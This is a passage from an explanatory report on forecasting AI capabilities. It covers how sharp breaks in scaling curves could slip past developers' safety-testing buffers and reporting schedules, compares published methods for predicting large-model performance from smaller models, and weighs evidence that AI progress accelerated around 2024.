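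The early policy also had a sixfold buffer, meaning that a test should trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute. This buffer is large enough for the interval between tests. A model that just fails to trigger one test is less than a sixth of the way to the dangerous level. By the next test it is less than two-thirds of the way there, so that test triggers in time.

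But the buffer works only if the danger is detectable at a sixth of the scale at which it appears. For a break with c1 = 0.4, a smooth curve has dropped by 6% at that point, while a sharp one has dropped by less than one part in a billion. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

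A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar weakness. It allowed the company to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that called for stronger ones. A model just below a sharp break can score far below a threshold even though a small increase in scale would take it across.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets its reporting interval in months instead of compute. Anthropic commits to publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose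 significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Reporting on a fixed schedule guarantees less warning if progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with an example in which effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. The next table converts these rates into growth between reports.

| Time between reports | Growth at the normal rate | Growth at double the rate |
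|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 9 times |

In this example, even a six-month gap is narrower than the old fourfold interval at the normal rate, but more than twice as wide as that interval at double the rate. The rules for extra analyses could make up for the wider gap, but they depend on Anthropic noticing that a model is more capable or more dangerous, and it might not notice a sharp break in one untested ability.

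More frequent testing also leaves less time for each test. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval between tests from three months to six. It had completed one round three days late and found that the extra time improved the results. A rushed test may fail to bring out an ability the model has, in which case testing early gives no protection.

A developer can also act before a test shows anything. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on expectations gives earlier warning when progress follows a trend. It is less useful for an ability whose scaling curve breaks sharply, because the earlier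 trend would give no reason to expect the break.

People outside the company get even less warning. Caballero and colleagues say that organisations with little compute, such as universities, may forecast less accurately because they can't make as many measurements. They have to rely on what developers publish, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, notes that the Risk Reports still depend largely on self-reporting. The current policy guarantees a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

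## Forecasting a large model from small ones

Developers forecast the performance of large models from small ones even though the scaling curve may break sharply beyond the range they fitted. Some methods extrapolate the loss, while others extrapolate a benchmark score or the score on an easier version of the benchmark. They also differ in how far beyond the fitted models they extrapolate.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

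The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then extended the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any of the run's results. The final loss lies close to the fitted line on the published plot, but OpenAI gave no figure for the error.

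OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to hard problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but the geometric mean, which corresponds to the average logarithm, is 9.5%. Early progress on hard problems can therefore change this measure noticeably while barely changing the average pass rate. However, a correct forecast of the average logarithm does not determine the average pass rate.

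OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

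A thousandfold extrapolation registered in advance is good evidence that some coding results follow a trend. But OpenAI fitted the formula only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. This left out the problems on which an ability might have appeared suddenly. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict, citing the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the downward trend of earlier models.

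### Forecasting an average over tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) ran a more open test in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and published the results. They forecast the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using experiments that took a three-hundredth of the compute needed to train it.

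They then forecast the error rate averaged over 17 tasks, using about a twentieth of the target model's compute. The table shows how far off the forecasts were for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
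| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

Averages are easier to forecast because misses in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks with similar error rates each missed independently by about 20%, the forecast of the average would typically be off by about 5%. The 0.05% result is therefore probably partly luck. The misses of 2.9% for RefinedWeb and 3.6% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens are safer guides to the method's accuracy.

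The accuracy also depended on one compute-intensive model with 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues removed it from the fit of error rate to loss, the forecast went from being off by 0.05% to being off by 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which a model with 154 million parameters beat chance by at least 10 percentage points. Lourie and colleagues later found a predictable trend on the same 46 tasks only 39% of the time. A good forecast of the average is therefore little help in predicting performance on a particular task, especially one that small models cannot yet do.

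### How errors compound in a two-stage forecast

Gadre and colleagues used a two-stage forecast, which predicts loss from compute and then task accuracy from loss. Loss follows a fairly reliable trend, which helps with the first stage. The second stage can use data from other developers' models, as long as a given loss corresponds to roughly the same accuracy in those models. This is useful when the forecaster's own small models all score near chance.

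The disadvantage is that an error in the first stage feeds into the second. Suppose a task's accuracy depends on the loss L as

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(8·(L − 2)))

If a forecaster predicts a loss of 2.00 and the true value is 2.03, they will predict an accuracy of 50% when the true accuracy is 44%. A 1.5% error in the loss becomes an error of 6 percentage points in accuracy because the accuracy curve is steep there. At a loss of 2.50, where accuracy is below 2%, the same error in the loss would change the predicted accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

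The forecaster also has to estimate the accuracy curve, usually from weaker models. If these models all have losses of 2.3 or higher, a curve with 9 in place of 8 and 2.03 in place of 2 matches their true accuracies to within half a percentage point. But at the predicted loss of 2.00, it gives 57%. This makes the combined forecast 13 points too high, even though both stages fitted the small models well. The two errors can also partly cancel, but a forecaster can't know that they will.

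### Apple's direct law

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, published by Apple researchers in December 2025, proposes skipping the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* models accuracy as a function of training compute C:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

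The formula has only two constants, but it can follow an S-shaped curve. For example, if accuracy is 10% at 10^20 FLOP and α is 0.25, the law gives the following values.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.07% |
| 10^19 | 1.7% |
| 10^20 | 10% |
| 10^21 | 27% |
| 10^22 | 48% |
| 10^23 | 66% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived the same shape for tasks where every token of an answer has to be right. The direct law therefore produces the kind of bend that all-or-nothing marking creates, without extra constants for a break.

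The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. To test the law, they fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast the benchmark scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They also fitted a BNSL with one break, which has six constants. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points on each of the 12 benchmarks.

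| Benchmark | What it tests | Direct law | BNSL | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 1.86 | 5.55 | Direct law |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.68 | 1.55 | Direct law |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.19 | 3.63 | Direct law |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 2.59 | 4.24 | Direct law |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 5.59 | 8.07 | Direct law |
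| HumanEval | Programming | 1.71 | 2.93 | Direct law |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.51 | 0.45 | BNSL |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 1.51 | 0.87 | BNSL |
| HellaSwag | Plausible endings | 2.98 | 1.73 | BNSL |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.66 | 0.33 | BNSL |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 2.58 | 0.43 | BNSL |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.54 | 0.66 | BNSL |

Each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks. The direct law had a lower average error, 2.0 percentage points against 2.5, but most of the difference comes from ARC-Easy and GSM8K. Without those two, both formulas average 1.7 points. The result is a good reason to try the simpler formula first, but not to stop using BNSL. The direct law was also generally more stable when the researchers varied the cutoff between the models used for fitting and the models being forecast.

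They then compared both formulas with two-stage forecasts that used the loss on the correct answer. These forecasts had about three times the average error of the direct law and more than twice that of BNSL. The researchers attribute this to compounding errors, which are probably part of the reason, but their two-stage formulas also fitted the small models less well on average. A better formula for the second stage might have narrowed the gap.

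In this test, the researchers also did not try to forecast when a benchmark score would first rise above chance. They fitted the direct law only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The fitted constants are also specific to one mix of training data. When the researchers trained models only on C4, a collection of general web text, scores on code and maths stayed at chance, so a law fitted to the original mix would have been badly wrong.

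### Many attempts at each problem

When small models score near zero, researchers can measure the low scores more precisely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep trying each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the pass rate as successes divided by attempts. A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on a conventional test, but this method can distinguish it from a model that succeeds once in 5,000.

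Hu and colleagues fitted curves to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. In the more accurate version, they fitted a separate curve for each problem and used the loss on the correct answer to help with problems that small models rarely solved. The table compares the forecasts with the measured pass rates. HumanEval appears twice because they trained two series of models on different data.

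| Task | Forecast pass rate | Measured pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The often-quoted error of 0.05% is the lowest of four results. The target model was also close in scale to the fitted models. Hu and colleagues increased data in proportion to parameters, so the target used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest fitted model.

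Stopping after one or two successes also makes the estimated pass rate too high on average. If the true pass rate is 1%, the estimate averages about 4.7% when testing stops at the first success and about 1.9% when it stops at the second. Using the same stopping rule for every model makes comparisons more consistent but doesn't remove this bias.

The method does not work for multiple-choice tests because lucky guesses hide small improvements. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that scores on these tests are hard to forecast.

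Some tasks did not follow the expected trend even with many attempts. On five of eight tasks that required copying an unusual pattern from examples, performance improved faster and faster as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that needing several reasoning steps cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the usual law, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits progress. They suggested that a model may contain two ways of solving the same problem, with the one that improves faster with scale eventually taking over.

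An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to forecast. Suppose a model of relative size N has two mechanisms, one that succeeds with probability exp(−6·N^(−0.1)) and another that succeeds with probability exp(−20·N^(−0.5)). Suppose also that the better one determines the score.

| Relative model size | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0000002% |
| 10 | 0.85% | 0.18% |
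| 100 | 2.3% | 13.5% |

A forecaster with data up to a relative size of 10 sees only the first mechanism's effect and predicts 2.3% for the largest model, which scores 13.5%. Extra attempts would not improve the forecast, because the first mechanism produces nearly all the successes at the smallest size. Hu and colleagues could fit their explanation to the accelerating curves after the fact, but they did not use it to forecast such a curve.

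### Fine-tuning the small models

Another option is to fine-tune small models on the task and find the pretraining loss at which they begin to beat chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so while weaker, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models beat chance.

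They describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E, and as rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + S·max(E − L, 0)

B is the score at chance and S is the slope. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = q + k·(log D)^α

where q, k and α are constants. To make a forecast, they fine-tune saved versions of a small model on different amounts of data, fit both formulas together, and then reduce D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should start to beat chance without fine-tuning.

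Snell and colleagues tested this with the public OpenLLaMA language models on MMLU, GSM8K, and one test each of everyday knowledge and grammar. Their best estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true thresholds. In some cases, they could forecast the threshold from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

By the joint law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens would need about four times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1 nats, the method's largest error. That error is therefore about as large as the range over which the method can forecast. This makes the method's other output, a probability distribution over possible thresholds, more useful than a single value. On GSM8K and MMLU, the distribution peaked near the true threshold but had a fairly long tail.

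The forecast covers where improvement begins but not how high the score will go. It also requires training examples, so to forecast a dangerous ability, testers would have to collect demonstrations of it and train a model on them, which creates its own risk.

### Hinted scaling laws

Forecasters can also leave the small models alone and make the test easier. At Stanford, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models varying amounts of help with each problem. They call the amount of help the hint level, H. At H = 0, the model faces the original benchmark. They tried three kinds of hint:

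- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a worked solution, reworded so that it does not reveal the final answer.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence the choice of each token. The researchers add H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to those of the tested model.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. More help also had a similar effect to more compute, so the researchers fitted one S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to both:

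accuracy = max(F, G + (A − G)·σ(β1·c + β2·H + β3))

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, G is the lower end of the sigmoid, and F is a minimum score that keeps the curve flat for weak models. The constant β1 sets how much compute helps, β2 sets how much hints help, and β3 shifts the curve.

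The ratio β2/β1 is the number of powers of ten in compute that would raise the score as much as increasing H by 1. If β1 = 1.5 and β2 = 6, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 100. Suppose that F = G = 0 and A = 1, and that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would score 26% without hints. A model trained with 10^20 FLOP would score only 0.4% without hints, but 7% at H = 0.5 and 61% at H = 1. The higher scores are much easier to measure. The forecaster can fit the curve to them, then set H to 0 and c to 23 to predict the large model's score.

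The main test used Delphi, an open series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Without hints, every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, while the largest, trained with 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing and models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points.

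The accuracy of a thousandfold forecast came partly from repeated training runs, not just from the hints. Across nine choices of which models to fit, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers used all available seeds and 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each scale.

The researchers also tested truncation and masking, and averaged their forecasts. Across Delphi and several families of released models, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard fit. The tests included GSM8K, AIME (competition maths) and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions). This comparison makes hinting look somewhat better than it is, because the standard fit can be far off when it has only scores near zero. For one model family, it forecast almost 100% on AIME when the true score was 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points, while a guess of zero would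 have been off by 12.

Only Delphi is a true ladder trained on one data recipe, so the thousandfold result is based on one ladder and one benchmark. It is still the strongest published evidence here that a forecaster can predict what follows a long plateau. The main weakness is that every method needs extra information. Truncation and masking need reference solutions, and logit mixing needs a stronger teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the tested model. The teacher for Delphi was an existing 8-billion-parameter model with the reference solution in its prompt. Teachers from within the released families produced poor forecasts.

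Hints also help only if the model can use them. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% on GSM8K, even when they were shown a solution truncated just before the answer. And problems that neither people nor models can solve yet may have no reference solution to use as a hint.

### Learning curve shapes from earlier models

All the methods so far use a formula that people chose. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, from January 2026, instead describes a neural network, NeuNeu, that learns how scores usually develop. It was trained on 144 training runs of open models, each tested on 66 tasks. NeuNeu estimates a model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of text.

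Given the first 20% of a training run, NeuNeu forecast accuracy over the rest with a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a logistic formula that converts loss into accuracy. The logistic formula had the advantage of using the true future loss, but its curve was fitted to other runs, whereas NeuNeu used early scores from the run being forecast. About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network with these early scores, and about 10% came from the token probabilities.

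NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, up to five times the compute spent so far, whereas the other methods forecast an untrained large model from finished small ones. Its forecasts can still help a developer decide whether to stop a run. When the researchers compared pairs of runs after the first 20%, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would end up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic formula.

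NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow. The tests covered only classification tasks, so it is unclear how well NeuNeu would forecast performance at writing programs or solving open-ended problems.

### Which breaks each method can foresee

The next table compares how far the forecasts reached and how accurate they were. The errors measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the forecasts.

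| Method | What it forecast | Target's compute relative to the fitted data | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor (GPT-4) | Loss on code | At least 10,000 times | No figure published |
| Power law in log pass rate (GPT-4) | Results on selected coding problems | At least 1,000 times | No figure published |
| Two-stage (Gadre and colleagues) | Average over 17 tasks | About 20 times | 0.05–2.9% of the error rate for the largest model |
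| Direct law (Apple) | Single benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
| BNSL with one break (Apple's test) | Single benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | 2.5 points on average |
| Many attempts | Low pass rates | About 2.6 times | 0.05–19% of the pass rate |
| Fine-tuning | Loss at which a score leaves chance | Up to 4 times | Up to 0.1 nats |
| Logit mixing (Delphi) | GSM8K | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |
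| NeuNeu | Later scores in the same run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points on average |

The direct law can predict the bend that comes from marking whole answers right or wrong, if some models already score above chance. Using many attempts extends this to models with very low scores. Neither method can predict the effect of a faster-improving mechanism that does not yet show in the results.

A two-stage forecast can include a threshold at a particular loss, such as the one Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but the second stage can locate it only with data from models on both sides. Fine-tuning or hints can reveal a threshold before any model crosses it unaided, but only if they make small models start to succeed.

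NeuNeu can recognise a bend that resembles those in earlier training runs, though it has no basis for predicting a new kind. BNSL can continue a curve once a bend has begun, but it can miss a sharp break that lies ahead, as in the four-digit addition experiment. Most of these methods also have difficulty predicting a reversal, because the direct law, the hinted sigmoid and the usual formulas for accuracy as a function of loss only allow performance to improve with scale.

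If the scores, the token probabilities, and the results from the fine-tuned and hinted models all follow a flat or steady trend, a forecaster has no evidence of a coming break. That should somewhat lower the estimated chance of one, particularly within the range of extrapolation where these methods have worked before, but it does not rule one out.

### What to publish with a forecast

A forecast is most useful when other people can check it and see how it might fail. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. A registered forecast should include:

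- the exact benchmark, prompt, scoring rule and number of attempts
- the training recipe and data mix to which the forecast applies
- the scales and number of seeds in the fit, and how far the target lies beyond them
- every model or problem left out, with the reason
- forecasts from at least one other formula, and from a simple guess such as "no change"
- the errors of earlier forecasts over a similar distance, task by task

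Forecasters can often use existing data to test how well their method extrapolates. To forecast a model with ten times the compute of the largest one available, they can hold out every model within a factor of ten of the largest, fit a curve to the rest, and check how well it predicts the largest model's performance. If too few models remain for this test, they have little evidence that the method works over that distance.

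The forecast also needs a range and a separate estimate of the chance that the trend will break. Suppose a forecaster gives a range of 52% to 67%, with an 80% chance of containing the true score if the trend holds. If there is a 10% chance of a break, and the forecaster assumes nothing about where the score would land after one, the overall chance that the range contains the score is at least 72% (90% of 80%), but it can't be assumed to be higher. The 10% is partly a judgement, but publishing it lets readers see how much of the forecast's confidence depends on the trend continuing.

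## Changes of pace in AI capability over time

In public debate about AI progress, people usually plot capability against time rather than scale. They draw a line through the best score at each date and ask whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A bend in that line can come from a break in a scaling curve or from several other causes.

### Why a trend by date can bend

Suppose a capability score y depends on training compute C, and let x be the base-10 logarithm of C. Then the pace of progress is

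dy/dt = (dy/dx)·(dx/dt)

Here dy/dx is the slope of the scaling curve, or the gain in score from a tenfold increase in compute. dx/dt is the number of tenfold increases in compute that developers make each year, which depends on budgets and chips. If a tenfold increase adds 10 points and compute quadruples every year, dx/dt is about 0.6 and the score rises by about 6 points a year.

If several inputs matter, each contributes its own product, and the pace is the sum of those products. The table shows five changes that would each double the pace in this example.

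| What changes | Example | New pace |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling curve breaks | Tenfold compute now adds 20 points | 12 points a year |
| Compute grows faster | It grows 16-fold a year | 12 points a year |
| Developers add a new input | It grows tenfold a year and adds 6 points per tenfold | 12 points a year |
| Methods improve faster | Better algorithms add 6 points a year | 12 points a year |
| The yardstick stretches | A point now stands for half as much ability | 12 points a year |

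Scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. A benchmark can also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't, because scores stop rising once models can answer nearly every question.

An apparent change in the pace of AI progress could come from an uneven measurement scale, and this is hard to rule out. The essay *General capability* argues that no capability scale has a natural unit. It compares the best-known index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 115 to 130.

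A total can also start growing faster when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Similarly, the capability of the best model from any developer can start rising faster if a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

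### Epoch's Capabilities Index

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by Epoch AI, describes an index that combines models' results on nearly 40 benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the 17 models that set a new record. Of the 5,000 break dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest error.

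| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The faster pace is better established than its starting date, which could lie anywhere in a 17-month range. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and the scores of the earliest models are very uncertain. The record also barely rose in the year before the break. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, was only 0.8 points higher. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore be a recovery from an unusually slow year.

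Later results support the faster pace. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with 154 points. At 15.5 points a year, the record would have reached 166 by early September 2026, compared with 161 at the old pace. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. That month, Epoch estimated the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index shows a faster pace than before 2024 but no second acceleration.

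### Testing for a change of slope

An analyst can test for a bend by fitting

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − T)

where T is the date of the possible break, b is the slope before it, and d is the change in slope. As with the Chow test, a standard test of whether d differs from zero works only if the analyst fixed T in advance, for example at the release of the first reasoning model.

The test becomes too lenient if the analyst chooses the break date T after seeing the data. Random variation makes almost any series look bent somewhere, and a search over dates finds the place where it looks most bent. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. A fairer method is to simulate many straight trends with the same amount of noise, search each one for its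 best break, and check how often the improvement in fit is as large as in the real data.

Epoch AI compared its two-line fit with a single line using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra constants. The two-line fit scored better on both, with a Bayes factor of 5.7 in its favour. But Epoch counted the break date as one ordinary constant, which is probably too small a penalty for a date chosen from 5,000. In resampled data, the two-line fit scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. Epoch did not compare it with a smooth acceleration, though its *Capabilities Index* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

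Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curve shapes to early data and tested which one best predicted later data. It used four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and another to other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

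Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. Its researchers also knew about reasoning models before they chose that split. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Developers had not focused their training on that test's format, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. However, the test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

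A one-off jump can distort forecasts. If a trend of 8 points a year gains an extra 8 points at once, an analyst will measure an average of 12 points a year over a two-year period that includes the jump. Extending that average would overestimate later progress, because the underlying pace is still 8 points a year.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and research. Minutes are a natural unit, but the time horizon still depends on which tasks METR includes.

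METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the estimates using a larger set of tasks. The last two columns below are calculated starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Period | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | Not given | 13 times | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 48 times | 255 hours |
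| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | Not given | 300 times | 1,600 hours |

The forecast ranges from less than two 40-hour weeks of work to about 40 such weeks. The interval for the middle row alone allows growth of 23-fold to 113-fold. For the full series, the doubling time on the old tasks was almost the same, and METR gave it an interval of 162 to 223 days.

Part of the speed-up came from changing the tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old task set and 89 days on the new one. The new set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says they probably follow a slightly different trend. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

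In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, lowering recent horizons by up to 20%. If the newest horizon in an 18-month series fell by 20% and the oldest stayed the same, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93. The correction therefore doesn't explain the faster trend.

The series has since become hard to extend. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Starting from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, the horizon would reach 16 hours in April 2026 if it doubled every 89 days, in June if it doubled every 131 days, and in October if it doubled every 196 days. The May estimate therefore fits the faster trends better, but it can't show whether the pace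 has changed since November. In *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, Poleg gives newer doubling times from METR's results file of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member says that forecasts made a month earlier already seemed much too conservative. The 2019–2025 trend had implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026.

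### Did pretraining stop paying off?

In late 2024, many people thought progress was slowing. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that progress had hit a wall.

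Improvements can shrink from one model to the next without a break in the scaling curve. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute, if divided well between model size and training data, cuts the reducible loss by about 29%. Each tenfold step therefore removes less loss than the last, even though the exponent stays the same. The increase in compute between models may also vary. According to estimates listed by Epoch AI, GPT-4 used about 68 times the training compute of GPT-3. A successor with ten times GPT-4's compute would be a little over half as large a step on a logarithmic axis.

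OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 11.4 points higher on Epoch's index than the first GPT-4, which had scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5. The gain was larger, but it took almost two years instead of one, so the pace fell from 7.2 to 5.8 points a year. These figures are rough because the intervals for the two older models are each about 18 points wide.

GPT-4.5 also scored 5 points lower than o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. GPT-5 then scored 150, and Epoch AI's researchers argued in September 2025 that it had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was getting more from further training of a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26), which is about three times its estimate for GPT-4 and about an eighth of its estimate for xAI's Grok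 4. Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.

Total training compute explains little of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The late-2024 reports of disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs may have been accurate but a poor guide to the overall pace of AI progress, since developers found other ways to improve their models. Outsiders can't tell whether the pretraining curve changed slope without published results from a series of models of increasing size up to GPT-4.5.

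People continued to believe that AI progress was slowing after the evidence had stopped supporting it. The forum post *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* says that the public perceives a slowdown while technical capabilities are improving rapidly, especially in reasoning and research. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) notes that the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes for o1 to 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in less than a year. It explains that the improvement was mostly in coding agents, which most people never use, while earlier models already answered everyday questions well enough.

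### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

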